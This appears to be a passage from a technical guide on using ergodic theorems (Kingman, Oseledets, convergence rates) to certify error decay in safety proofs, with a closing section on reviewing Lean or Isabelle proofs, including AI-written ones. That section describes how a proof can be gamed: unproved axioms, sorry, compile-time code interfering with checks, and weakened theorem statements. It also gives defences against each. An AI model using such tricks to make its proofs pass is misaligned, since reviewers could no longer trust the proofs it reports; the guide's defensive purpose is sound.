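Dividing by n and letting n grow makes the term with N vanish, and by Birkhoff's theorem the fraction of bad points converges. For example, if l(x) = −2, ε = 0.1 and 1% of the points are bad in the long run, the upper limit of u(n, x)/n is at most −1.9 + 0.019 = −1.881. As N increases, the set of bad points shrinks to nothing, so their long-run fraction tends to 0 for almost every x. The upper limit is therefore at most l(x) + ε for every ε > 0, and u(n, x)/n converges to l(x).

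If l(x) is minus infinity, the same argument works for every K with l(x) replaced by −K. To remove the assumption that u(1, x) ≤ 0, Gouëzel subtracts the Birkhoff sum of u(1, x) from u(n, x). The difference is a subcocycle that satisfies the assumption, and the sum divided by n converges almost everywhere by Birkhoff's theorem.

It remains to show that, when T is ergodic, the limit is the asymptotic average. For the upper bound, fix N and cut the orbit into blocks of length N. There are N ways to place the cuts, and each point of the orbit starts a block in exactly one of them. Averaging the N resulting inequalities gives

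u(n, x) ≤ (1/N) × (u(N, x) + u(N, Tx) + … + u(N, Tⁿ⁻¹x)) + boundary terms.

The boundary terms come from incomplete blocks near the two ends and tend to 0 after division by n. Birkhoff's theorem then implies that the limit of u(n, x)/n is at most the integral of u(N, x)/N for every N.

For the lower bound, it is again enough to prove the case where u is never positive. Applying Fatou's lemma to −u(n, x)/n then shows that the integral of the limit is at least the asymptotic average.

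### Certifying decay with one finite calculation

In the ergodic case, a single integral can bound the growth rate, even though the rate is a limit as n tends to infinity. The rate is the infimum over n ≥ 1 of the integral of u(n, x)/n, so the integral for any single N is an upper bound. If this integral is −c for some c > 0, the rate is at most −c. When u is the logarithm of an error's amplification, the error in almost every run eventually stays below e^(−bn) for any b < c, though the step from which this holds depends on the run.

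If the true rate is negative, some finite N is enough to prove it, because the rate is an infimum, and an infimum below zero requires at least one value below zero. If the rate is zero or positive, no N is enough, and a program that tries N = 1, 2, 3 and so on will never stop.

The upper bound uses Birkhoff's theorem but not Kingman's. A Lean user can therefore certify exponential decay by proving only the inequality with the blocks, without first formalizing Kingman's theorem. Kingman's theorem also shows that u(n, x)/n has a limit and that the bounds come arbitrarily close to it.

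The integral has to use the stationary distribution. Suppose the example service cuts an error by 10% in each OK step and multiplies it by 20 in each FAULTY step. A new service starts OK, so its error always falls in the first step. But the long-run rate is (20/21) ln 0.9 + (1/21) ln 20, or about +0.042, so the error grows. An author who doesn't know the stationary distribution can instead show that the mean of u(N, x) is below some −c < 0 from every possible starting state, because its stationary average is then below −c too.

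Without ergodicity, the integral averages over regimes, so it can be negative even if the error grows exponentially in one of them. The general bound replaces the integral with the conditional expectation of u(N, x)/N given the invariant sigma-algebra, so each regime can be checked separately. Gouëzel proves that these conditional expectations converge to each regime's true growth rate as N grows.

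### An error whose mean never falls

Suppose an error doubles with probability 1/3 and halves with probability 2/3 at each step, independently of the other steps. Its expected value stays the same, since

(1/3) × 2 + (2/3) × (1/2) = 1.

The logarithm of the error is a Birkhoff sum, so N = 1 gives the exact rate:

(1/3) ln 2 − (2/3) ln 2 = −(1/3) ln 2 ≈ −0.231.

The error in almost every run therefore shrinks by about 21% per step over the long term, even though the mean error never falls. After 30 steps, the typical error is 2⁻¹⁰, or about a thousandth, of its original size. More than half of the mean comes from runs in which the error has doubled at least 20 times. These are roughly one run in 5,000, and their errors are at least 1,024 times their original size.

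A test based on the expected error would therefore miss the decay. But if the expected error does shrink exponentially, so does the error in almost every run, because the mean of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the mean. A negative growth rate still allows rare large errors. In this example, the probability that the error reaches 1,024 times its original size at some point is 1/1,024.

### Two matrices that cancel each other

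For a quantity that is truly subadditive, choose at each step one of the two matrices

diag(2, 1/2) and diag(1/2, 2)

with equal probability. The first doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the other does the reverse. This is the temperature and pressure example in random order. If S is the number of times the first matrix has occurred minus the number of times the second has, the product of n matrices is diag(2^S, 2^(−S)), and the logarithm of its norm is |S| ln 2.

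After one step |S| is 1. After two steps it is 0 or 2, each with probability 1/2, so its mean is 1. After four steps its mean is 1.5. Dividing these means by the number of steps gives bounds of 1, 0.5 and 0.375 times ln 2. The mean of |S| grows only like √n, so the true rate is 0. The bound falls slowly, dropping below 0.001 × ln 2 only after about 640,000 steps.

Every bound is positive, so this method cannot prove that the errors shrink, and they do not. S is a random walk that goes up or down by 1 with equal probability, so almost every run returns to its original state infinitely often. Almost every run also exceeds any given amplification infinitely often, even though a rate of 0 rules out exponential growth.

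Multiplying both matrices by 0.7 introduces damping and gives diag(1.4, 0.35) and diag(0.35, 1.4). This adds ln 0.7, or about −0.357, to every bound.

| Steps N | Bound without damping | Bound with damping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.336 |
| 2 | 0.347 | −0.010 |
| 4 | 0.260 | −0.097 |
| 100 | 0.055 | −0.302 |
| True rate | 0 | −0.357 |

Two steps are enough to show that the damped system is stable, but one is not, since either matrix can lengthen a vector by 40%. The norm of the two-step product is 1.96 if both matrices are the same and 0.49 if they differ, and these cases are equally likely. The mean logarithm of the norm is therefore negative exactly when 1.96 × 0.49 is below 1. Since 1.96 × 0.49 = 0.9604, a proof assistant can check this without calculating any logarithms. The result covers almost every run, but there are exceptions, such as a run that always picks the same matrix,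 where the error grows by 40% per step.

In larger systems, the computation needed for such a check can be a serious obstacle. With two possible matrices there are 2^N products of length N, which is about a million for N = 20. Doubling N never makes the bound worse, but increasing N by 1 may not improve it. In the undamped example, three steps give the same bound as two. Measuring vectors with a different norm doesn't change the true growth rate, but it can make the bound negative at a smaller N.

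The method gives only upper bounds, so it cannot prove that an error grows. For some matrices, the determinant gives a lower bound, because the norm of a d × d matrix is at least the dth root of the absolute value of its determinant. Both undamped matrices have determinant 1, so their products have norm at least 1 and the growth rate cannot be negative.

A small change to the system can make a growth rate of exactly 0 positive. Harry Furstenberg showed in 1963 that independent 2 × 2 matrices of determinant 1 have a rate of 0 only in special cases. As *Invariance Principle and dynamics* (2026) explains, one such case is when almost all the matrices preserve the same finite set of directions. The undamped matrices preserve the two coordinate axes. If the system also rotates the vector by 45 degrees in 1% of steps, no finite set of directions is preserved by all the matrices, and the error grows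 exponentially in almost every run.

### Weaker assumptions

Many natural quantities satisfy the subadditive inequality only almost everywhere, but Isabelle's definition requires it for every x. The lemma `subcocycle_AE` therefore constructs a true subcocycle that agrees with the original almost everywhere. For each n ≥ 2, its value at x is the smallest of the original u(n, x) and all the sums given by splitting the n steps into two shorter stretches. The inequality then holds everywhere, and the values change only on a set of measure zero.

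An inequality with a constant error, u(n+m, x) ≤ u(n, x) + u(m, Tⁿx) + C, is even easier to handle, because adding C to u gives a subadditive quantity with the same growth rate. A later "gapped" generalisation, which cites Steele, also allows a limited number of steps to be skipped between the stretches of n and m steps.

Isabelle's requirement that every u(n, x) be integrable is stronger than necessary. PlanetMath's *Kingman’s subadditive ergodic theorem* requires only that the positive part of u(1, x) be integrable. *Convergence to Stable Laws for Products of Random Matrices* (2026) attributes to Furstenberg and Kesten a version for independent random matrices that limits how large the matrices are but not how close to zero they can get.

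This matters for a system that sometimes resets its error to zero. The logarithm of the amplification is then minus infinity, but Lean, for example, defines the logarithm of 0 as 0, which would make a vanished error look like an unchanged one. One can avoid both problems by replacing u(n, x) with a new quantity, equal to the larger of u(n, x) and −Kn for some large K, or to −Kn when the product is zero. The new quantity is still subadditive, and it is integrable if the positive part of u(1, x) is. Any upper bound on its rate is also an upper bound on the original rate.

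A system that does not start from a stationary distribution needs more care here than it did for Birkhoff averages. If all the matrices are invertible, dropping the first step of a run does not change its growth rate, so the earlier results about other starting distributions still apply. If a matrix is singular, dropping the first step can change the growth rate. For example, a first step that resets the error to zero makes the whole product zero, however unstable the later steps are.

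Kingman also proved a decomposition that explains why the finite bounds are too high. *Effective Multiplicative Ergodic Theorems for Banach Space Cocycles* states that a subadditive cocycle is the sum of a Birkhoff sum with the same growth rate and a nonnegative subadditive remainder. In the damped example, the Birkhoff sum is n ln 0.7 and the remainder is |S| ln 2. The mean of the remainder, divided by N, is the gap between the bound and the true rate. Gouëzel's file on Kingman's theorem does not include this decomposition.

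### The Gouëzel–Karlsson refinement

Kingman's theorem gives the total growth over a long run but not how that growth builds up. Gouëzel and Karlsson (2020) prove in *Subadditive and multiplicative ergodic theorems* that the growth is almost additive at many times n.

Let T be ergodic, and let u have a finite growth rate A. Dropping the first ℓ of n steps leaves u(n−ℓ, T^ℓ x). By subadditivity, the drop u(n, x) − u(n−ℓ, T^ℓ x) is at most u(ℓ, x), which is about Aℓ by Kingman's theorem. But it could be much lower. The refinement shows that for almost every x there are infinitely many good times n, and numbers δ_ℓ that tend to 0, such that

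|u(n, x) − u(n−ℓ, T^ℓ x) − Aℓ| ≤ ℓδ_ℓ

for every good time n and every ℓ from 1 to n. So at a good time, every initial stretch of the run has contributed roughly its full share. Good times are common. For any ρ > 0, there is a set of points of measure at least 1 − ρ where the good times have upper density at least 1 − ρ, with the same δ_ℓ for the whole set.

The proof measures growth backwards from the end of the run. We subtract An from u(n, x) so that A = 0, and suppose that T is invertible. Let b(n, y) = u(n, T⁻ⁿy), the growth over the n steps that lead to y. If y = Tⁿx, the drop above equals b(n, y) − b(n−ℓ, y), with both terms now evaluated at y.

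Call n bad if b(n, y) − b(n−ℓ, y) ≤ −cℓ for some ℓ from 1 to n. Start at a large time N and go back to 0, by ℓ steps from a bad time and by one step from any other. Each stretch of ℓ steps lowers b by at least cℓ. The single steps together raise b by at most MN, where M is a constant from Birkhoff's theorem. Since b(N, y)/N tends to 0, b(N, y) is eventually at least −N, which gives

−N ≤ MN − c × (the number of bad times up to N).

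So at most a fraction (M + 1)/c of the times are bad, which is small if c is large. The theorem also requires this fraction to be small when c is small. Gouëzel and Karlsson prove this by working in blocks of s steps, over which the average growth per step is tiny by Kingman's theorem, and by considering only large ℓ.

The last part of the proof returns to the original direction of time, where y changes with n. Here the proof needs most times to be good for most y, not just infinitely many good times for each y, so that most x also have many good times.

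Isabelle has a complete proof of this theorem. Gouëzel and Karlsson describe the formalization as a test of whether proof assistants are usable for current research. The formal version is slightly more general because it does not assume that T is ergodic. It removes the assumption that T is invertible by passing to the natural extension.

For the paper's application to maps that never increase distances, start at a point x₀ and let x_n be its image under the first n maps, composed so that each new map acts before the earlier ones. The distance from x₀ to x_n is subadditive, so by Kingman's theorem x_n moves away at some speed A. The geometric theorem shows that it also keeps to a direction. To define a direction in a general metric space, Gouëzel and Karlsson compare distances to a faraway point z, using the function

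h(y) = d(y, z) − d(x₀, z).

Limits of such functions as z goes to infinity act as directions. In a flat plane with z going east, −h(y) tends to the distance y lies east of x₀. For almost every run, the theorem gives a limit function h such that −h(x_n)/n tends to A, so all of the long-run speed is progress in one direction. The proof takes z = x_n at a good time n, which gives an h with h(x_ℓ) ≤ −(A − δ_ℓ)ℓ for every ℓ from 1 to n. A compactness argument then finds one h that works for every ℓ.

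Isabelle checks the hardest ingredient in the proof of this geometric theorem, but the rest has only an ordinary proof. *Theory Gouezel_Karlsson* explains that formalizing the full theorem would require implementing too many further notions in the current Isabelle/HOL.

### Lyapunov exponents and Oseledets' theorem

The Lyapunov exponent of an error vector v is the limit of (1/n) ln ‖P(n, x)v‖. Kingman's theorem gives only the largest exponent. For linear differential equations, the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Multiplicative ergodic theorem* instead uses the upper limit, which exists even when the limit does not.

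Suppose the system picks diag(2, 1/2) with probability 2/3 and diag(1/2, 2) with probability 1/3. An error in the second coordinate alone doubles with probability 1/3 and halves with probability 2/3, as in the earlier example, so its exponent is −(1/3) ln 2. An error with any nonzero component in the first coordinate has exponent +(1/3) ln 2, because that component eventually dominates.

Oseledets' theorem generalizes this pattern. In the version in *Multiplicative Ergodic Theorems*, T is ergodic but need not be invertible. There are finitely many exponents λ₁ > λ₂ > … > λ_k, and λ_k may be minus infinity. For almost every x there are nested subspaces F₁(x) ⊃ F₂(x) ⊃ … ⊃ F_k(x), where F₁(x) is the whole space. A vector in F_i(x) but not in F_{i+1}(x) grows at rate λ_i. In the example, F₂(x) is the second coordinate axis. In general the subspaces depend on the run, and A(x) maps F_i(x) into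 F_i(Tx).

If T and the matrices are invertible, *The Multiplicative Ergodic Theorem of Oseledets* gives a splitting of the space into subspaces, one for each exponent. This version requires the positive parts of ln ‖A‖ and ln ‖A⁻¹‖ to be integrable.

If the largest exponent is negative, every error shrinks, so a stability proof does not need Oseledets' theorem. The theorem is needed when some errors persist harmlessly. For example, a vehicle may be able to drift safely along a road, while errors in its distance from the centre line must shrink to zero. An error along the road never shrinks, so the largest exponent is 0, and Kingman's theorem does not show whether sideways errors shrink. Oseledets' theorem shows which errors decay and how fast.

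An Isabelle author can get the exponents, but not the subspaces, from Kingman's theorem. The largest factor by which a matrix expands k-dimensional volumes is submultiplicative, like the norm, so its logarithm also has a growth rate. This rate is the sum of the k largest exponents, counting an exponent more than once if several independent directions share it. For 2 × 2 matrices, the sum of both exponents is the integral of ln |det A|. In the example, both determinants are 1, so the exponents add up to 0.

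For a nonlinear system, A(x) is the derivative of T at x, and by the chain rule P(n, x) is the derivative of Tⁿ at x. The exponents then describe only infinitesimal errors, and a result about errors of finite size needs a further argument. Infinite-dimensional systems are harder still. Gouëzel and Karlsson point out that (1/n) ln ‖Aⁿv‖ may have no limit even when A is a single bounded operator on a Hilbert space.

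No proof assistant is known to have a proof of Oseledets' theorem. Results about Lyapunov exponents can be stated using only definitions. For example, the *Margulis–Ruelle inequality*, which bounds a system's entropy by its positive exponents, has been stated in Lean, but proving it there was still an unsolved benchmark problem in June 2026.

There are at least two ways to fill the gap. One is to derive Oseledets' theorem from Gouëzel and Karlsson's geometric theorem, using the fact that invertible matrices preserve distances on the space of positive definite matrices. Isabelle already has the ergodic part of that proof but lacks the geometry. Another is to apply Kingman's theorem to volumes and then construct the subspaces with linear algebra. This is probably easier to formalize, since it requires no new theory of metric spaces.

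## Getting from a limit to a finite running time

Suppose a contract allows the service to be FAULTY for less than 5.5% of its first million steps. Birkhoff's theorem does not prove that the service will meet this limit, even though the long-run fraction is 1/21, or about 4.8%. Changing the first million steps of a run leaves its long-run fraction unchanged, so that fraction alone implies nothing about those steps. To guarantee anything about a fixed number of steps, we have to prove more about the system than ergodicity.

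### Why no rate holds in general

Multiplying both of the service's transition probabilities by the same factor s, say 10⁻¹², leaves the stationary probability of FAULTY at 1/21 and the shift ergodic, but lengthens the average OK period to 100 trillion steps. After a million steps, about 95% of runs have had no FAULTY step and nearly all the others have been FAULTY at every step, so almost no run has a fraction near 1/21. The same happens for any number of steps N if s is small enough. Ergodicity and the value 1/21 are therefore not enough to derive a number of steps after which most runs have a fraction near 1/21.

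Fixing the map does not guarantee a rate of convergence if the quantity can still vary. Krengel proved in 1978 that this is true of every ergodic, invertible map that preserves length on the interval from 0 to 1. For any sequence of positive numbers a_n that tends to 0, however slowly, there is a set A such that, for almost every x, the gap between μ(A) and the fraction of the first n steps spent in A exceeds any given multiple of a_n for infinitely many n. By Gouëzel's result on oscillations, the gap is also smaller than e/n infinitely often, for any e > 0. Requiring the quantity to be continuous does not help either, since Krengel also found continuous functions whose averages converge slowly, according to *Quantitative time-averaged spherical means along equidistributed spirals* (2026).

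*Slow convergence of Birkhoff ergodic averages* (Ryzhikov, 2025) gives a short proof of this kind of result. Suppose f = 1 everywhere, so that every time average is 1. For any height h, the Rokhlin–Halmos lemma provides a set B such that B, TB, …, T^(h−1)B do not overlap and together have measure 0.01. If h is a trillion and f is changed to 0 on all these sets, the space average becomes 0.99. But an orbit that meets a zero usually meets a very long stretch of them. After a billion steps, about 99% of orbits have an average of 1 and about 1% have an average of 0. The remaining 0.002% or so entered or left a stretch of zeros on the way. The time average therefore differs from the space average by at least 0.01 for nearly every orbit.

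Next, we wait until the averages have settled near 0.99, add even longer stretches of zeros with a total measure of 0.001, and repeat. Each round leaves an error at a later time, which we can make as late as we like. In a second note, *Slow convergence almost everywhere of ergodic averages*, Ryzhikov (2025) points out that such an error can stay almost constant from step N to step N^(N^N). An operator who sees a steady average for a very long time therefore cannot conclude that it has converged.

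These slow quantities depend on events spread over very long periods, and the averages of simple quantities often converge faster. For example, the fraction of time that a strictly alternating system spends in its first state is within 1/(2n) of 1/2 after n steps. For systems in continuous time, *The full diapason of convergence rates of Birkhoff averages for ergodic flows* (2026) shows that the rate can be anything from 1/t to arbitrarily slow, depending on the quantity. Convergence faster than 1/t is impossible unless the quantity is constant. An explicit rate therefore requires information about the particular system, as *Optimal rates of uniform convergence for weighted Birkhoff averages* (2026) also notes.

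### A time that exists but is unknown

Isabelle's library can remove one of the two obstacles, which is that the waiting time depends on the run. By Birkhoff's theorem, the FAULTY fraction of almost every run eventually stays within 0.01 of 1/21. Gouezel's `Egorov_lemma` then gives a single N such that, with probability above 95%, the fraction stays within that range from step N onward.

The proof shows only that a suitable N exists. For each N, the runs whose fraction stays that close from step N onward form a set. These sets grow with N and together contain almost every run, so for some N the set has measure above 0.95. The same argument applies if the service is slowed down a trillion times, so it gives no upper bound on N.

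Avigad, Gerhardy and Towsner show in *Local stability of ergodic averages* that a program cannot always calculate a suitable N. They construct a computable map and a computable set for which no program can bound the rate of convergence. If a computable map is ergodic, however, a program can bound the rate of mean-square convergence for any computable, square-integrable f.

One way to see this is to let g be f minus its space average, write A_n g for the average of g over n steps, and let ‖g‖ be the square root of the integral of g². Cutting m steps into blocks of n gives

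‖A_m g‖ ≤ ‖A_n g‖ + (n/m) ‖g‖ for every m ≥ n.

The program tries n = 1, 2, 3, … until ‖A_n g‖ is below ε/2, which von Neumann's theorem guarantees will happen. From step 2n‖g‖/ε onward, the mean-square error stays below ε. Without ergodicity, the limit may differ between runs, so the program has no known limit to subtract from f.

### Bounds that hold for every system

Some finite-time statements hold with the same constants for every measure-preserving map. By the maximal inequality, for example, the chance that an average ever exceeds a level b is at most the integral of |f| divided by b. For the service, this bound was 9.5% at b = 1/2. At b = 0.06 it is much weaker, at 79%, and it does not improve as the run gets longer.

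Other bounds limit how often the averages can swing. Count an ε-fluctuation each time the average changes by at least ε between two steps, using pairs of steps that do not overlap. Neri (2025), in *The pointwise ergodic theorem on finitely additive spaces*, quotes a theorem by Jones, Kaufman, Rosenblatt and Wierdl for invertible maps:

μ(at least k fluctuations of size ε) ≤ C × (integral of |f|) / (ε√k).

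The constant C is the same for all systems. Slowing the service down delays the swings but does not add any, so the bound still holds.

Errett Bishop had earlier bounded upcrossings, in which the average climbs from below a to above b. The probability of k upcrossings falls at a rate that depends only on the gap between a and b and the size of f. Later work made this rate exponential, according to *Every Borel automorphism without finite invariant measures admits a two-set generator* (2015). Neri and Powell (2024), in *On quantitative convergence for stochastic processes*, explain how to turn bounds on crossings into bounds on swings of size ε. If the averages lie between 0 and 1, that interval can be cut into pieces no longer than ε/2, which takes 200 pieces for ε = 0.01. Every swing of size ε crosses at least one whole piece, so bounding the crossings of each piece bounds the number of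 swings.

A bound on the number of fluctuations gives a bound on how soon a stable stretch must begin. Suppose the averages of a run make at most five ε-fluctuations. Then at least one of the six ranges from step 1 to 10, from 10 to 100, and so on up to 100,000 to 1,000,000 contains no fluctuation. So there is some n ≤ 100,000 such that the averages stay within ε of each other from step n to step 10n.

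Terence Tao called this property metastability. For the pointwise theorem, Avigad, Gerhardy and Towsner state it as follows. For all λ₁, λ₂ > 0 and every function K, there is an n such that

μ(|A_m f − A_n f| > λ₁ for some m from n to K(n)) ≤ λ₂.

The statement for all functions K is equivalent to Birkhoff's theorem. If every n eventually failed, we could let K(n) be a step by which n has failed, and the statement would be false for this K. Unlike a rate of convergence, n has an explicit upper bound when f is square-integrable. The bound depends on K, λ₁, λ₂ and ‖f‖ but not on the map.

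Metastability requires the same n to work for most runs, but in the example the quiet range could differ between runs. Neri's paper uses a counting argument due to Powell to find a common range. Suppose that all but a share λ/2 of runs make fewer than φ fluctuations, and take more than 2φ/λ successive ranges. If a run fluctuated with probability above λ in every range, leaving out the exceptional runs would still leave a probability above λ/2 for each range. The remaining runs would then fluctuate in more than φ ranges on average, which is impossible because each makes fewer than φ fluctuations. So in at least one range, all but a share λ of the runs are quiet.

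The resulting bounds are enormous. For the service with ε = 0.01, λ = 0.05 and ranges from n to 10n, Neri's formula allows about 1.45 million × C² ranges. If C were 1, the bound on n would have more than a million digits.

A stable average can also be far from its limit. If the service is slowed down by a factor of a trillion, its FAULTY fraction is stable over the first million steps in almost every run, but is nearly always 0 or 1. A safety case that requires the fraction to be near 1/21 by a certain date therefore cannot rely on metastability.

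### When only finite unions count

Neri uses these uniform bounds to extend Birkhoff's theorem to finitely additive measures. Under such a measure, the size of a union of finitely many non-overlapping sets is the sum of their sizes, but this can fail for an infinite sequence of sets. For example, the density of a set of integers is the limit, as N grows, of the fraction of integers from −N to N that belong to the set. Neri extends density to sets whose fractions do not converge, and adding 1 to every integer preserves the resulting measure.

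Let the integers be times, and consider the earlier controller, whose OK and FAULTY periods are each twice as long as the last. From every starting time, the FAULTY fraction keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3, so the usual form of Birkhoff's theorem fails at every point. But the switches become so rare that the starting times within a million steps of a switch have density zero. From every other starting time, the next million steps are all OK or all FAULTY, so the fraction stays at 0 or 1 throughout those steps.

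Neri proves that this holds in general for invertible maps, provided that the sets in the statement have a measure. For all ε, λ > 0 there is an N such that, for every k,

μ(the averages stay within ε of each other from step N to step N + k) > 1 − λ.

For an ordinary measure, this is equivalent to convergence at almost every point, but for a finitely additive measure, neither statement implies the other. The proof of Neri's version starts from the fluctuation bound on a finite cycle of points, transfers it to any system, and then applies the counting argument. In this version, the set of runs whose averages stay close may depend on the horizon k. That doesn't affect an operator with a finite horizon, since the same N works for every horizon. But the theorem gives no value for N, and only the metastable version has an explicit bound.

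### Rates from decaying correlations

A usable rate requires knowing how quickly the system forgets its state. Let c_k be the covariance between f now and f k steps later, which is 0 if the two are independent. The variance of the time average is

(1/n) × (c_0 + 2(1 − 1/n)c_1 + 2(1 − 2/n)c_2 + … + 2(1/n)c_(n−1)).

If the absolute values of the covariances have a finite sum, the variance of the average of n terms is at most σ²/n, where σ² = c_0 + 2|c_1| + 2|c_2| + …. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average is off by δ or more with probability at most σ²/(nδ²).

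For the service, the probability that a FAULTY service is FAULTY again k steps later is 1/21 + (20/21) × 0.79^k. The number 0.79 = 1 − 0.01 − 0.2 is the second eigenvalue of the transition table. The largest eigenvalue is 1, and the difference between them, 0.21, is the spectral gap. So c_k = (20/441) × 0.79^k, and

σ² = (20/441) × (1 + 2 × 0.79/0.21) = (20/441) × (1.79/0.21) ≈ 0.387.

After 10,000 steps, the standard deviation of the FAULTY fraction is about √(0.387/10,000), or 0.0062. Two standard deviations shrink to 0.005 after about 62,000 steps. If the steps were independent with the same probability of FAULTY, about 7,300 would be enough. The actual number is about 8.5 times larger because FAULTY steps come in outages that last five steps on average, and 10,000 steps contain only about 95 outages.

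Two standard deviations cover about 95% of runs if the distribution is close to normal, but proving this requires a central limit theorem. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only 75%. Guaranteeing 95% with Chebyshev's inequality alone requires σ²/(n × 0.005²) ≤ 0.05, which gives about 309,000 steps. These figures assume a stationary start. If the service starts OK, the probability that the fraction is off by more than 0.005 is at most 21/20 times as high, so the 5% bound becomes 5.25%.

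For the slowed-down service with s = 10⁻⁶, the spectral gap shrinks to 0.21 × 10⁻⁶, and the number of steps rises from 62,000 to about 69 billion.

For a larger chain, the author can bound the decay without finding any eigenvalues. The bound uses β, the sum of the smallest entries in each column of the transition table. For the service, β = 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.21. Each step multiplies the influence of the starting state by at most 1 − β, so if f lies between 0 and 1, |c_k| ≤ (1 − β)^k/4. This gives σ² ≤ 2.14 for the service, which is more than five times the true value but does not require the stationary distribution. If β is 0, the author can try the transition table for two or more steps. Some number of steps will work if the chain is finite, irreducible and aperiodic.

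### From one date to every later date

Chebyshev's inequality covers one step n at a time. To cover every later step as well, we can combine it with the maximal inequality, using the kind of decomposition that Avigad, Gerhardy and Towsner use. Let f lie between 0 and 1 with space average m, and let σ_K be the standard deviation of its average over K steps. Then

f = A_K f + u − u∘T,

where u∘T(x) = u(Tx) and u is the mean of the Birkhoff sums S_0 f, …, S_(K−1) f. Since u lies between 0 and K/2, the telescoping part u − u∘T contributes at most K/(2n) to an average over n steps. This is at most δ/2 once n ≥ K/δ. The integral of |A_K f − m| is at most σ_K, so by the maximal inequality its time average ever exceeds δ/2 with probability at most 2σ_K/δ. Therefore

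μ(|A_n f − m| > δ for some n ≥ K/δ) ≤ 2σ_K/δ.

For the service, with K = 10 million and δ = 0.01, σ_K is about 0.0002, so with probability at least 96% the FAULTY fraction stays within 0.01 of 1/21 from step one billion onward. The bound is crude, but it gives a value for the N that Egorov's lemma leaves unknown.

### Growth rates by a given date

Subadditive quantities have an additional source of error. In *Rate of convergence of the mean for sub-additive ergodic sequences*, Auffinger, Damron and Hanson (2018) separate the difference between u(n, x) and n times its growth rate into two parts, the deviation of u(n, x) from its mean and the deviation of that mean from n times the growth rate. The second part, divided by n, can converge to 0 arbitrarily slowly, even for a deterministic sequence, because any sequence x_n for which x_n/n decreases is subadditive. For example, x_n = n/ln(n +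 1) has growth rate 0, but x_n/n does not fall below 0.01 until n is about 10⁴³.

Proving that an error shrinks within a given number of steps needs only an upper bound, which can be found by grouping the steps into blocks. In the damped example, the logarithm of the norm over two steps is 0.673 or −0.713 with equal probability, so its mean is −0.020 and its standard deviation is 0.693. When these two-step blocks are added up, the mean of the total takes about 9,400 steps to fall two standard deviations below zero. With blocks of 100 steps, the mean is about −30 and the standard deviation about 4.2, so a single block is enough. Longer blocks need more computation, but they can be used to prove decay within far fewer steps.

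*Effective Multiplicative Ergodic Theorems for Banach Space Cocycles* does something similar for Oseledets' theorem, in a limited sense of "effective". Think of the vehicle that may drift along the road but must not drift sideways. Suppose that, for a given run and every n, the logarithms of the largest expansions of length and area over n steps stay within H + δn of their limiting values, and the logarithm of the nth matrix's norm is at most B + δn. If δ is small enough, errors in the slower-growing subspace grow by a factor of at most

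C × exp(n(λ₂ + 7δ)) for all n ≥ N,

where C and N depend only on δ, H, B and the exponents. The theorem converts one finite-time bound into another, so the author still has to find H. Since H varies between runs, a guarantee by a given date also requires a bound on the probability that H is large.

### What exists in formal form

Machine-checked results of this kind are still few.

| Result | Formal version |
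|---|---|
| One waiting time for most runs | Isabelle, in Gouezel's entry, without a value |
| Maximal inequality | Lean, in a fork of Mathlib by Reis from December 2025 |
| Limit on total movement in mean square | Lean, 2026, with explicit constants |
| Fluctuation or upcrossing bounds for single runs | None known for ergodic averages |
| Metastability for single runs | None known |
| Effective multiplicative ergodic theorem | None known |

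The third row refers to *A blueprint for the formalization of norm-variation of multiple ergodic averages* (van Doorn, Durcik and colleagues, 2026), which studies averages that combine two or more commuting maps. For two maps, it considers the mean-square changes between averages at any increasing sequence of times and shows that the square root of the sum of their squares is at most 2³⁴⁴ times a measure of the functions' size. Setting the second function to 1 gives the result for ordinary averages. If |f| ≤ 1, these averages can make at most 2⁶⁸⁸/ε² jumps of size ε in mean square, where 2⁶⁸⁸ has over 200 digits. The result does not cover single runs.

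Someone writing a formal proof that needs upcrossing bounds could start from martingales. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (2025) cites a formalization of Doob's martingale convergence theorems in Mathlib, and the classical proofs of these theorems rely on upcrossing inequalities. According to *Fluctuation bounds for ergodic averages of amenable groups* (2019), Bishop's argument covers both martingales and ergodic averages.

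The service's bound of 309,000 steps follows from the covariances and Chebyshev's inequality, which is in both Isabelle and Mathlib, so an author can formalize the bound without Birkhoff's theorem. In their blueprint, van Doorn and colleagues require an explicitly defined constant in every inequality, not just a proof that one exists. The same rule would be useful in safety proofs, because an operator cannot work out how long to wait from a theorem that begins `∃ N`.

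## Checking a finished proof, including one written by AI

Suppose a vendor gives a reviewer a Lean or Isabelle project and claims it proves that the service is FAULTY less than 5% of the time in the long run. The reviewer does not have to follow the proof, since the kernel checks every step. But the kernel does not check whether the theorem describes the vendor's service, so the reviewer has to read the final statement, its hypotheses and the definitions it uses. The reviewer does the same work whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof.

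### Look for gaps and extra axioms

The quickest check is for missing proofs. The reviewer should rebuild the project from its source and, if it uses Lean, run `#print axioms` on the final theorem. Mathlib's theorems normally depend on at most three axioms, called `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, so any other entry, such as the `sorryAx` of an unfinished proof, needs an explanation. An author can also write `axiom kingman` followed by a statement of Kingman's theorem, and Lean will accept it without a proof or a warning. If that statement omits a condition, the axiom may be false, and any statement can then be proved from it.

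In Isabelle, the command `thm_oracles` lists the places where a theorem's proof bypasses the kernel, including any use of `sorry`. It does not list axioms, so the reviewer should also search the source files for `axiomatization`.

Large AI-written libraries particularly need this check. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes how thousands of AI agents translated 26 textbooks into Lean to produce Atlas, the library whose version of Birkhoff's theorem came up earlier. According to SourcePulse's *atlas-lean by facebookresearch*, Atlas has 46,203 declarations, of which 92.7% have proofs. About 3,400 have no proof, and any theorem that depends on one of them is not fully proved either.

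Lean files can also run programs while they compile, so an author could interfere with the check. *Lean Eval* describes how the AI benchmark lean-eval guards against this, and reviewers can copy its method. The benchmark keeps each theorem's statement in a file that solvers may not edit. A program called comparator checks the submitted theorem against that file in a sandbox, and two proof checkers, Lean's own and NanoDa, must both accept the proof. The Lean Kernel Arena tests such checkers on invalid proofs and ranks them first by how few they wrongly accept. In a safety case, the customer should control the file containing the statement, so that the vendor cannot weaken the claim unnoticed.

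### Read the definitions

Groupe Calcul's slides on Atlas (2026) point out that compiling is necessary but not sufficient. An expert or a language model must also judge whether the Lean code faithfully represents the textbook. A language model's approval is much weaker evidence than the kernel's, because the model can make the same misreading as the one that wrote the code.

Default values are easy to misread. In Lean and Isabelle, a function must return a value for every input of the right type, so the libraries assign a value where ordinary mathematics has none. This value is usually 0, which is often the best possible score in a safety claim.

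| Quantity, as the author defined it | What the system really does | Formal value |
|---|---|---|
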